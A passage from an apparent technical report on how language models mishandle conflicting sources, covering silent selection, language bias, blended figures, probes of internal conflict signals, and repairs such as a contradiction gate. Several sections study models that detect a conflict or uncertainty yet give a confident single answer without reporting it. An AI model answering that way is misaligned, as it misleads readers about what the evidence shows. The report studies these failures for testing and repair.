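| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 (0.4%) |

For GPT-5.2, then, the format accounts for a large part of the failure but not most of it, since 63% of the answers still gave one name without comment. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the result fairly represents a cheap, fast system that answers lookup questions. It is little evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do with more time to think, and no evidence about newer models.

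Long inputs also led to answers that gave neither name. At 25,000 words, Yi-1.5 9B did this in 1,316 of 2,400 answers. A test that only counts answers with both names would not distinguish this from silent selection, even though the model may not have found the statements. Controls in which the input gives only one name can separate the two failures.

The researchers isolated the effect of language by swapping the languages of the two statements and keeping everything else the same. If the model then answered with the other name, it had followed the language. In the long collections that mixed English with another language, GPT-5.2 followed the English statement both before and after the swap in 273 comparisons, and the statement in the other language both times in 29. It followed English more often whichever language the question was in.

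When statements conflicted, the bias against Russian was the most consistent across all twelve models, even though they could generally find a name in Russian text when nothing contradicted it. In the longest collections, the models chose Chinese statements most often. Many models also favoured statements in the language of the question.

The paper plays down this effect, concluding that something other than language settled at least 90% of cases. That looks like a mistake, because it compares the count for each pair of languages with 1,200, the total number of comparisons across all ten pairs, when each pair has only 120. With the right total, GPT-5.2's answer followed the language in 649 of 1,200 long comparisons, or 54%. Some of those matches will be coincidence, but coincidence can't explain 273 wins against 29.

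A model summarising Russian and English sources on a Russian company might give the English figure each time, and nothing in the summary would show that the Russian filings differ.

Agents that search the web and write long reports can make the same kind of error. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, sorted such agents' mistakes into categories after reading samples of their logs. One category, "Contradiction Neglect and Sourcing Bias", covers agents that don't reconcile conflicting sources and rely too heavily on early or prominent ones. These two faults are better scored separately, because an agent can depend on one source when nothing contradicts it, or cite many sources and still overlook a conflict between them.

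### Counting copies as confirmation

Several citations make a claim look well supported, but they add little if every page repeats the same press release. This was the most common fault Zhao and colleagues found when they audited 256 answers from the search assistant Yuanbao. All 256 had passed a correctness check, but 85 (33.2%) cited several pages whose support went back to one origin. The number of answers that passed every step of the audit also happened to be 85.

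The paper's example shows why an answer key can't catch errors in how an answer uses its sources. Four answers correctly say "1945". The first cites two independent sources, and the second cites three pages with a common origin. The third ignores a page in the search results that disagrees, and the fourth cites such a page as if it agreed. All four get full marks for correctness.

The 33.2% shows how often the cited evidence was weaker than it looked, and only indirectly how often the model made an avoidable mistake. Zhao and colleagues point out that no truthful answer can pass the independence step if every supporting page that the search returned has the same origin. Even then, the answer could tell the reader that the pages share a source.

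The problem doesn't seem to be unique to Yuanbao. When three open-weight models wrote their own answers from the same search results, 52% to 84% of their answers failed at or before the independence step, compared with 44% of Yuanbao's. These shares include answers with a missing or single citation. The open-weight models' answers hadn't first passed a correctness check, so a direct comparison would be biased against them.

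Copies do more harm when sources conflict. Suppose three news sites reprint a company's claim that it has 240 employees, while an official filing gives 310. A reader who counts pages sees three against one, but each figure has only one source, and the filing may well be the better one. The effect of repetition in the needle experiments suggests that a model could make the same mistake, although those experiments repeated a sentence within one text. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* also cites Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), who found that repetition can lead models to prefer an unreliable source to a highly credible one.

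A tester can check for this by starting with one document on each side, then adding two reworded copies of one of them, each of which names the original. The copies should not change the model's answer. As a control, the tester can instead add two documents with independent evidence for the same side, which would make it reasonable for the model to lean that way. If the answer shifts equally in both versions, the model is responding to the number of documents, regardless of whether their evidence is independent.

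Recording each document's origin while building the test is safest, because LLM judges vary greatly in how well they work it out afterwards. Zhao and colleagues had open-weight judges label 1,160 answers with the first step each answer failed, if any. GLM-5.3-Flash chose the correct label 87% of the time, while Gemma 4 31B, at its high reasoning setting, did so 22% of the time.

### Blending sources that disagree

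When one source gives 240 employees and another gives 310, a model may write "about 275", which is in neither source. "Between 240 and 310" is little better, because it suggests that the true figure could be anywhere in that range, when the evidence supports either 240 or 310.

A model can also blend conflicting claims by inventing an explanation for the difference. For example, it may write that a company has 240 full-time staff and 310 in total. This resolves the conflict very well if a source draws that distinction. If no source does, the model has turned a contradiction into a defeasible conflict by making up the missing condition. The answer that gave *Prison Break* both a premiere date and a release date is a similar case.

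The Yuanbao audit found 16 answers that mentioned a conflict but didn't say which source held which position. This is the audit's closest category to blends, which it doesn't count separately. Only five answers with a conflict passed every step. "Estimates vary" at least warns the reader, but the reader can't follow it up without knowing which source gave which estimate.

Blending is easier to spot when the conflicting values are far apart. With 240 and 310, a script can search for any number in between, which would be impossible with 240 and 241. To catch invented explanations, the tester can run the item twice, once with a sentence that separates full-time from total staff and once without it. If the model draws the distinction both times, it isn't getting it from the documents.

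### Contradicting a cited source or another page of the report

The errors so far concern conflicts already in the sources, but a model can also create a new conflict by misreporting a source it cites. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, measured such misreporting in Wikipedia-style articles by eleven research agents. In December 2025, the agents wrote about the subjects of 100 recent, highly rated Wikipedia articles and were told not to consult Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each agent's article into statements and compared them with the pages cited for them and with facts from the Wikipedia article.

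Here are the results for five of the systems:

| System | Supported by the cited page | Contradicts the cited page | Contradicts Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 67.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 67.0% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 61.4% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 57.4% | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 2.9% | 24.7% |

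Among the nine systems with usable citations, between 2.9% and 6.9% of statements contradicted the cited page. At a rate of 4%, a report with 150 cited statements would contain about six such errors.

LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the lowest conflict rate, but also the lowest support rate. It cited very little, and a statement without a citation can't conflict with a cited source. The conflict rate is therefore hard to judge without the support rate. For Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, the two rates add up to about 71%. The remaining statements had a citation that neither fully supported nor contradicted them, or that the checker perhaps couldn't open, for instance because of a paywall.

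The method may also exaggerate some conflicts. If a sentence had no citation, Wang and colleagues assigned it the next one in the text, assuming that a citation at the end of a paragraph covers everything before it. When that assumption is wrong, the checker compares the sentence with a page that isn't its source.

The last column instead measures how often statements contradict Wikipedia. Such a statement may still match its own source, because the source disagrees with Wikipedia or is out of date. The column is best read as a rough error rate, assuming that a well-reviewed article is usually right.

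Neither measure shows whether a report contradicts itself. If a report gives a company's headcount as 240 on page 2 and 310 on page 9, and each figure links to a source that supports it, both pass the citation check. Reports written by several agents seem especially prone to such contradictions, because different agents may supply different sections.

The due-diligence study offers an indirect estimate. Across its three arrangements, the report contained both planted figures in 262 results, but the judge passed only 235. In at least 27 of those 262 results, about 10%, the report therefore included both figures without handling the conflict properly. Some of these reports may have mentioned the discrepancy but compared the figures incorrectly, and others may have printed them in different places as if each were true.

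A direct test is not difficult if the tester knows the planted facts. For each fact, a script or an LLM judge collects every statement in the report on that subject, and the tester checks whether the statements agree and whether any disagreement is flagged in the report. This test covers only the planted conflicts. Finding every contradiction in a long report would require comparing each statement with all the others, or 11,175 comparisons for 150 statements.

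### How to recognise each error and test for it

| Error | How it looks on the page | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the conflict out | A full section on finances that never mentions the disputed figure | Plant a conflict and log which figures the agents read, passed on and wrote |
| Losing it at the hand-off | Sections that are each accurate but rest on different documents | Give both documents to one worker, then one each to two workers |
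| Silent selection | "Revenue was $40 million", with a correct citation | Rotate the values through every position, vary the repetitions and count the answers that give one side |
| Favouring a language | The English source's figure wherever the sources differ | Swap the languages of the two statements |
| Counting copies as confirmation | "Three sources confirm this", with links to three reprints | Add reworded copies of one side, then independent evidence instead |
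| Blending two values | "About 275 employees" | Use values far apart and search for numbers in between |
| Inventing an explanation | "240 full-time staff and 310 in total" | Run the item with and without a source that draws the distinction |
| Mentioning a conflict without attributing it | "Estimates vary" | Require each value to appear with its source |
| Contradicting a cited source | A figure with a link to a page that gives a different one | Compare every cited statement with its page, and report support and conflict together |
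| Contradicting itself | 240 employees on page 2 and 310 on page 9 | Collect all the statements about each planted fact and compare them |

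## Finding out why a model missed a contradiction

Several causes can produce the same wrong output. In the retention manual, page 4 tells staff to delete records after thirty days and page 19 tells them to keep the records for a year. If a model given the manual answers only "31 March 2026", page 19 may never have reached it. The model may also have received both pages but given more weight to page 4, or detected the conflict and left it out of the answer. Raising the limit on input length helps if page 19 was missing, but not if the model received it and gave it little weight, so it makes sense to find the cause before choosing a repair. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

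| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement was missing | Search the exact text the model received, then supply the two statements alone | One statement is absent, or the model flags only the short version |
| Position | Run the item with the statements in both orders | The answer changes with the order |
| The model registered the conflict but didn't report it | Show the same text and ask only whether anything conflicts | The model names the right pair |
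| Memory overrode the text | Ask without the documents, then rebuild the item with invented names and values | The model gives the same answer without the documents, and flags the invented version |
| Training rewarded answering | Run the version with a missing fact, and state that declining is acceptable | The model also answers when a fact is missing, or declines once it has permission |
| Training text contained few such cases | Compare models that differ only in their training data | The model trained with such cases flags more contradictions |

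The tester should first rerun each missed item several times without changing it. If the model mentions the conflict in two out of five of these runs, one success after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. A miss can have more than one cause, so it is better to run every practical check than to stop at the first that works.

### Evidence that never reached the model

A system may cut a long document to fit a limit, a search tool may return only an extract, and a file converter may drop a footnote. If the missing text contained one of the two contradictory statements, the model can't compare them, and the tester records a miss.

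*Contradiction Error Taxonomy and Truncation Confound Analysis* (2026) shows how much incomplete text can matter in a test of whether models recognise that biomedical evidence contradicts a proposed answer. Of the 23 items labelled as contradictions, nine (39%) had incomplete evidence text. The paper counts seven items (30%) in which the contradictory part was missing and two in which it was degraded. However, its item table marks two of the seven as still showing part of the contradiction, so a better count may be five missing and four degraded.

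GPT-5.5 recognised 4 of the 23 contradictions. It recognised 3 of the 14 (21%) with complete evidence, so truncation doesn't explain most of its failures. The paper gives the model a best case of 5 out of 15, although it recognised only four in total.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. A second human reviewer, applying strict criteria, agreed that the evidence contradicted the answer in only 13 of the 23 items. GPT-5.5 recognised three of the nine items that had both complete evidence and an agreed label, but nine items are too few to give a reliable percentage. Even for all 23, the interval in the companion file *Contradiction recall ladder data* runs from about 7% to 37%. People can find these cases hard too, as the second reviewer recognised none of the seven contradictions on a first pass through 30 items.

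GPT-5.5 called the evidence "insufficient" in 14 of its 19 misses. That response is correct if the contradictory passage was missing from the input. If the passage was present, it is a serious error, because the reader learns only that the evidence is incomplete when it actually refutes the answer. The most common fault when the passage was present was treating a cautiously worded finding as no finding.

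To check for missing evidence, the tester needs a log of the text the model received, not the original files. In a system with several agents, each agent needs its own log, since a worker agent may have received a figure that the lead agent did not. If the log contains both contradictory statements, the tester can ask a lookup question about each, such as how long page 19 tells staff to keep records. If the model can answer both questions but still doesn't mention the conflict, the cause is something other than missing evidence.

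### The order of the documents

Yang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of position in conflicting documents. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items from ten existing datasets. In about 30% of the items, GPT-5 wrote the conflicting evidence or added dates. The rest keep their original text. They tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two GPT-OSS models and two Llama 3.1 models.

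| Conflict type | Example | Items | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A real finding that metformin reduces lung fibrosis in mice, and invented findings that it doesn't | 1,004 | 61.5% correct |
| Inferential | Premises that lead to different conclusions about whether a conductor loved music | 787 | 44.3% correct |
| Temporal | Documents from different years that place a researcher at different universities | 960 | 68.0% correct |
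| Granularity | Reviews of a cup of noodles that differ in detail and focus | 1,020 | Balance 20.2 |
| Perspective | Arguments for and against a longer school day | 1,010 | Balance 29.8 |
| Ambiguity | Two men called Peter Cusack, a musician and a rugby league player | 1,000 | Balance 20.5 |

The first three types have a correct answer. For the other three, the model should write a summary that covers all the documents, and the **Balance score** measures how evenly it drew on them:

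1. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, calculates how probable the finished summary is given each possible subset of the documents.
2. A script works out how much each document raises that probability on average when it joins a subset. This average is the document's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.
3. The script sets negative values to zero and converts the rest into shares that add up to 100%.
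4. It calculates how unequal the shares are.

With $n$ documents and their shares sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(n)}$, the score is

$$\text{Balance} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,p_{(i)}$$

The score ranges from 0, when the documents have equal shares, to 1, when one document supplied everything. For two documents with shares of 31% and 69%, the score is 0.38, or 38 on the table's percentage scale. The score agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 to 0.52).

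For Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the attributed contribution on the ambiguity items, which have about three documents each. Its share was 38.4% on granularity items and 35.0% on perspective items, which have more documents. Earlier documents also received larger shares in the other six models.

The 69% is less relevant to contradictions than it looks, because two men with the same name can both exist. If a model's summary covers mainly the musician, the summary is incomplete, but the model hasn't chosen between incompatible statements.

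It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from position. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents, "Evidence 1" still supplied 59.0% on ambiguity items for Llama 3.1 8B and 55.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the description doesn't specify whether "Evidence 1" refers to the document now in first place or the one originally there. If it refers to the new first document, the result supports a position effect. If it refers to the original one, the model may be favoring something in the document itself, such as a more famous subject.

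#### Steering as a causal test

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded the activations for all the documents together ($c$) and for each document alone, and averaged the single-document activations ($\mu$). They reasoned that $c$ should be close to $\mu$ if the model gave each document equal weight. But $c$ was shifted towards the first document at every layer.

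From 20% of the items, they calculated the average direction from $c$ back to $\mu$:

$$u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\lVert \bar\mu - \bar c \rVert}$$

They then added $u$ to the activations at every step while the model answered the remaining items. The documents and the question stayed the same.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before / after | GPT-OSS-20B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential: correct | 24.8% / 37.0% | 35.7% / 45.7% |
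| Misinformation: correct | 27.5% / 35.4% | 51.8% / 56.0% |
| Temporal: correct | 19.5% / 38.7% | 63.2% / 64.1% |
| Ambiguity: Balance (lower is better) | 41.5 / 30.8 | 39.8 / 28.8 |
| Granularity: Balance | 34.4 / 25.8 | 21.8 / 24.0 |
| Perspective: Balance | 36.9 / 27.7 | 34.5 / 32.0 |

Eleven of the twelve results improved, so the edited direction affects how the models use the documents. It is less certain that the edit works by correcting position bias. The Balance score ignores order, so a summary based entirely on the last document scores as badly as one based entirely on the first. An alternative edit, which increases reliance on the supplied text in general, raised Llama's temporal accuracy to 34.7%, most of the way to 38.7%. The single-document prompts are also shorter and contain fewer conflicts, and $u$ may capture those differences too.

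#### Why other studies find a recency bias

In the needle experiments, models often favoured the last of several statements when the statements were near the end of a long text and some distance apart. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both lines of research, so the preference can't be a fixed property of that model. The position of the question can't explain the difference either, because the question comes after the documents in both.

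The difference in tasks may explain it. In the needle experiments, the model gives one name from one long text. In ContextConflict, it summarises several short, separate documents, and a writer who covers sources in order may well say more about the first. Varying the task while keeping the documents the same would settle the question, but neither study did this.

The swapped-order control is enough to show whether the answer to an item depends on position. It doesn't work if the order carries meaning, for example when a later clause amends an earlier one. Even a clear position effect explains only which date the model gave, not why it left out the other.

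### A conflict that the model registers but doesn't report

The simplest check is to show the model the same text in a new conversation and ask only whether anything in it conflicts. Models in the tax study flagged many contradictions this way that they had not mentioned while calculating. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the conflict, but not that it did so the first time, because the new question prompts the comparison.

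With an open-weight model, researchers can look for signs of the conflict in the model's activations as it processes the original task. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the input contains a conflict. Yang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and measured them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random conflicting input than to a random consistent one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For most of the six types, AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and the pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B.

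The high scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the consistent inputs. For misinformation, they removed the false documents, and for ambiguity, they kept only the documents about one person. The conflicting version therefore often had more documents and was longer, so a probe could separate the two versions without detecting any conflict. But length can't fully explain the scores, because the researchers also removed documents to make the consistent version for news articles with different political slants, and there the probe stayed near chance.

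These news articles are an example of implicit conflict. The probes also did worse on FOLIO, a set of logic problems where finding the conflict takes several steps. Another possible explanation for that result is that the prompt that generated the FOLIO conflicts allowed GPT-5 to leave the premises unchanged about half the time, and a probe can't distinguish an unchanged item from its consistent copy.

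An older experiment, reported in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), avoids the difference in the number of documents by giving Llama 3 8B one passage at a time. Each passage either agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it. A probe distinguished the two cases with about 90% accuracy, and was most accurate around the 14th of the model's 32 layers. A separate probe, which predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, kept improving until the 16th layer. This is consistent with the model detecting a conflict before it selects a source. However, the main dataset used swapped names, so the first probe may have detected odd text rather than the conflict.

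#### Why a readable signal may not affect the answer

Researchers train a probe to find any pattern inside the model that separates two kinds of input. The model may not use that pattern. To find out, they have to change the pattern and see whether the model's answer changes.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, did this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They presented a false claim either confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or as "an unverified rumor", then asked what colour the grass was. The models repeated the claim more often after the confident version. The researchers found the direction $s$ in the activations that separated confident from doubtful wording, and swapped the values along it between matched prompts:

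$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Here $h_L$ is the activation for the doubtful prompt, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the values along $s$ for the confident and doubtful prompts. If the model uses the value along $s$, the edit should make it produce "purple" more often on the doubtful prompt.

Swaps across several layers closed about a third of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen2.5, on average. Adding the effects of swapping both ways, so that a perfect result would be 200%, gives totals of 68% for Qwen2.5, 56% for Llama 3.1 and 30% for OLMo 2. Random directions had almost no effect.

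The signal was much less useful for changing the models' behavior on another task. A direction learned from facts about states separated confident from doubtful prompts about countries almost perfectly, and a direction learned from countries did the same for states, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But editing the direction at one layer shifted the models' choice of source by at most 0.038, compared with a natural gap of 0.45 to 0.49. This may be partly because the edit covered one layer at a time, since single-layer edits were also weaker within a task.

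An edit can also work without involving the property it is supposed to represent. When Shih and colleagues added a second direction, the average swap closed 69% of the gap instead of 33%. But directions built from shuffled confidence labels did at least as well in all 99 trials. A similar control would make the steering experiment on position more convincing.

An AUC of 0.85 shows that a trained classifier could distinguish the inputs using information in the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model knew about a contradiction and withheld it.

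### Memory that overrides the text

If one of two conflicting documents agrees with what the model learned in training, the model may answer from memory without comparing them. To check for this, the tester can ask the question without the documents. If the answer matches the side the model chose earlier, the tester then rebuilds the item with invented names and values. If the model now mentions the conflict, it was probably relying on memory before. Memory is a less likely cause with a private retention manual, although the model could still have learned that thirty days is a common retention period.

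Studies of this cause often examine attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to the current one. In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that some heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the text, so switching off one group would make the model more likely to give the other group's answer.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division isn't stable, because the same head could favour memory in one input and the text in another. They tested Gemma 2B with false statements about capital cities. When the conflict was a single false sentence, switching off any of four influential heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When a coherent passage supported such a claim, switching off two of those four heads lowered the probability by 0.17 and 0.13.

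The effects also weren't additive. With a coherent passage, switching off the best head raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, explains differences in behaviour by the situation rather than by parts of the model. He argues that earlier studies disagreed because they compared three situations:

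| Situation | Main influence, according to the paper | How often GPT-5.5 followed the false text |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees one document | How coherent the document is | 98.4% |
| The model has already given its own answer | How well it knows the fact | 84.0% |
| The task names the source to use | The instruction | 100% when told to use only the document, 6.1% when told to use its own knowledge |

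When told to use only the document, the other four models also followed it every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still followed the document in 7.6% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%. In the second situation, GPT-5.5 gave up its own answer more often for obscure facts (94.6%) than for well-known ones (71.0%).

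The instruction had a large effect partly because the prompt told the models not to use the document and warned that it might contain errors. Also, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so for many of them it had no correct answer in memory that the document could contradict.

The two accounts conflict over what happens inside the model. Jeripity Venkata cites the memory and context heads as a basis for the competition in the second situation, though each head's function is dominant rather than exclusive. But Li, Chen and Tong found that influential heads switched between the memory and context roles when only the form of the false evidence changed. This weakens the case for the proposed mechanism but doesn't contradict the behavioural results, which don't depend on it.

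The framework is also hard to apply to two conflicting documents. The paper assigns that case to the second situation because models prefer the document that matches their memory, but it doesn't test this explanation. The needle experiments used invented names, so the models had no memory of them to match, yet they still picked one side without mentioning the conflict. Memory may decide which side a model takes on familiar subjects, but a model doesn't need it to pick a side silently.

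The effect of small changes in wording can also be mistaken for a stable preference. Across 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points (80 in their abstract). The largest change was in Qwen3 14B, between an ordinary question about a capital and the sentence opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They conclude that the choice between memory and text is not a stable property of a model. A tester who rebuilds an item with invented names should therefore keep the rest of the wording the same.

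### Training that rewards an answer

A model may recognise that a question has no supported answer and give one anyway because its training rewarded answers. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts $w$ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays whenever

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If wrong answers lose no points, a model with any chance of guessing correctly scores better on average by guessing than by declining to answer. When two contradictory statements are equally credible, the probability $p$ of guessing correctly is about one half, so declining scores better only if a wrong answer loses more points than a correct one gains. If every training problem has an answer, the model never gets a reward for declining.

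*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this effect. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. The paper compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

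A longer reasoning budget made answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The last stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. This result supports the reward explanation more directly than the 24% figure, which comes from only two pairs of models.

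AbstentionBench has three limitations. Its six kinds of question include missing details and false premises, but not conflicting sources. It used an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide whether a model had abstained, and the judge was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are old, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of December 2026 guess.

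To check for this cause, the tester can run the version with a missing fact. A model that is generally reluctant to abstain should answer that version too, if a guess is possible. In the tax study, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually declined when a fact was missing but rarely when the file contradicted itself. A general reluctance to abstain can't explain that difference, but a narrower effect of training could, because the contradictory file still contains a number that might earn the reward.

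The tester should also read the system prompt. An instruction such as "always give a direct answer" may cause the failure by itself. If the model mentions both retention rules after the tester removes that instruction, the tester doesn't need to look for a cause in its training.

### Training text with few contradictions

This report began with the hypothesis that training data contains few unmarked contradictions close together, so models respond as if one of the statements were absent. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

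Each training document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people. In the clean version, the two paragraphs about a person always agreed. The researchers then gave the trained model a new paragraph with a false detail about someone from the training documents, such as the wrong birth city, and asked for that detail. The model consistently gave the false detail, even when it had learned the correct one with high confidence.

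In other versions, they replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the details in the earlier paragraph with random ones and left the later paragraph correct. Even 1% was enough to change the result. Early in training, the model still followed the text, but as it got better at recalling details about the people, it came to answer from memory more often than from the text.

But the model also became worse at using text about people it had never encountered. With 1% inconsistency and every person appearing equally often, it answered only 31.5% of questions about them correctly at the end of training. When some people appeared often and most appeared rarely, as on the web, accuracy was 84.0%. In that case, the model relied on memory for the common people and on the text for the rare ones.

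Later training can reverse a model's preference for remembered answers. Pythia 6.9B gave the remembered answer in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18.3% after. For OLMo 7B, the share fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. But the direction of the change varies by model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that later training lowered reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3.

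The experiment supports one part of the hypothesis, that even a few contradictions in training can change how a model handles a conflict. It doesn't test the rest. The conflicts were between the text and the model's memory, and Kim and colleagues leave conflicts between documents to future work. The model also had to complete a sentence with one detail, so it couldn't report a conflict.

The result even suggests that putting more contradictions in the training text may not be enough to make models detect them. In these documents, the correct detail followed the false one without comment. The model learned to predict the correct detail despite the false one, which is a form of silent selection. To teach a model to report conflicts, the training text would probably have to include examples of someone reporting them. The logic inertia experiment doesn't settle this either, because its models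 may have answered "true" every time.

To test the hypothesis directly, a researcher could train three copies of an open model: one on documents without contradictions, one on documents with unmarked contradictions, and one on documents in which a comment follows each contradiction. The researcher would then ask all three the same questions about new pairs of conflicting documents. With a closed model, a tester can only compare how it handles an unmarked contradiction and the same pair of statements joined by "however" or "by contrast". If the model reports only the marked contradiction, that is some evidence for the hypothesis, but the added word also makes the conflict easier to notice.

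## Reducing the errors and checking the repair

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt, and the hardest is to retrain the model. Neither helps if one of the conflicting statements never reached the model. The system may then need a search that brings conflicting clauses together, like the two-stage search in CLASH, or agents with overlapping access to the sources. The repairs below are for a model that received both statements but didn't report the conflict.

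### Changing the prompt

An extra instruction takes little effort to add, and the obvious one to try is a request for balance. *ConflictScore* tested this by comparing three prompts on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B. For each of 100 controversial questions, the models received web pages on both sides and wrote a three-paragraph report on the question's main subject. The plain prompt didn't mention conflict. The balanced prompt told the model to hedge and acknowledge potential conflicts. The third added detailed rules, such as attributing information and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agree. The table shows the average share of contested claims in the reports, where lower is better.

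| Model | Plain | Balanced | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

No request lowered the score by more than two points, and the detailed rules raised it for Qwen3-32B. The metric may partly explain these results, since it can count "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as two contested claims even in a balanced report. The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it, so the scores are weak evidence that the reports failed to improve.

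In the studies already described, more specific changes, such as explaining when to use a "conflicting" label or no longer requiring the answer to be only a name, had larger effects.

Worked examples can also teach a model to decline. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, put five examples in the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question. Qwen2.5 3B then declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but it also declined 23.2% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%. The 7B version declined no more often than before, but it correctly explained the problem for 36.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%. The paper defines "unanswerable" to include contradictions, missing facts and false premises, but it doesn't score contradictions separately.

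### Asking the model to check the input

The next easiest repair is to send a second request. In Sadowski and Chudziak's verify task, the model receives the same statute, case and question as before, but it only checks whether the facts are sufficient and consistent instead of calculating an answer. It returns one of three labels: "none", "missing" or "contradiction". For Alice's contradictory file, GPT-5 mini returned "contradiction" and named the two filing statements, although it had calculated $6,621 from the same text.

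The **contradiction gate** turns that label into an abstention:

1. One call asks the model for the tax due.
2. Another call asks the same model to check the file. The two calls can run at the same time.
3. If the check returns "contradiction", the system replaces the tax figure with null. Otherwise it leaves the first answer alone.

| Model | Contradictions flagged | Clean files flagged | Abstention on contradictions: before / after | Clean accuracy lost |
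|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% / 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.3% | 0.7% | 14.8% / 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% / 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% / 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% / 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 4.4% | 43.2% / 78.4% | 0.0 |

The first four models, which were accurate on clean files, flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. With the gate, they returned the clean file's answer for 11% to 15% of the contradictory files, down from 63% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some clean files but lost no accuracy, because its answers for those files were already wrong.

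The gate works only because it ignores the label "missing". The models gave that label to 80% of the clean files, so a gate that reacted to any reported problem would have blocked more than 80% of them. The models were much more selective with the label "contradiction", and each gave it to at most 4.7% of the files that actually lacked a fact.

Another option is to use the extra computation to solve the case again and abstain if the answers differ. When Sadowski and Chudziak compared three solving runs from each accurate model, the answers differed on only 11% to 35% of the contradictory files, and on 3% to 14% of the clean ones. This check misses a contradiction when the model silently picks the same filing status every time. However, four of the six models ran at temperature zero, so more varied runs might have revealed more contradictions.

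The check was much weaker on some contradictions than on others. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts over filing status and 78% to 83% of those over marital status, but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. GPT-5.2 flagged 6% of the conflicts over dependents. The models were probably right not to flag some of these, because many of the pairs are defeasible conflicts, but an organisation still can't rely on the check to catch them.

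Because both calls use the same model, the second can miss the same things as the first. A different model might catch some of them, but the study didn't test this. The second call roughly doubles the amount of text to process because it has to read the whole file and statute again, although it returns only a label.

### How many of the flags are right

The study's test set had slightly more contradictory files than clean ones. In ordinary work, contradictions are probably much rarer, so even a low false-flag rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose an office processes 1,000 files and 20 of them contain a contradiction:

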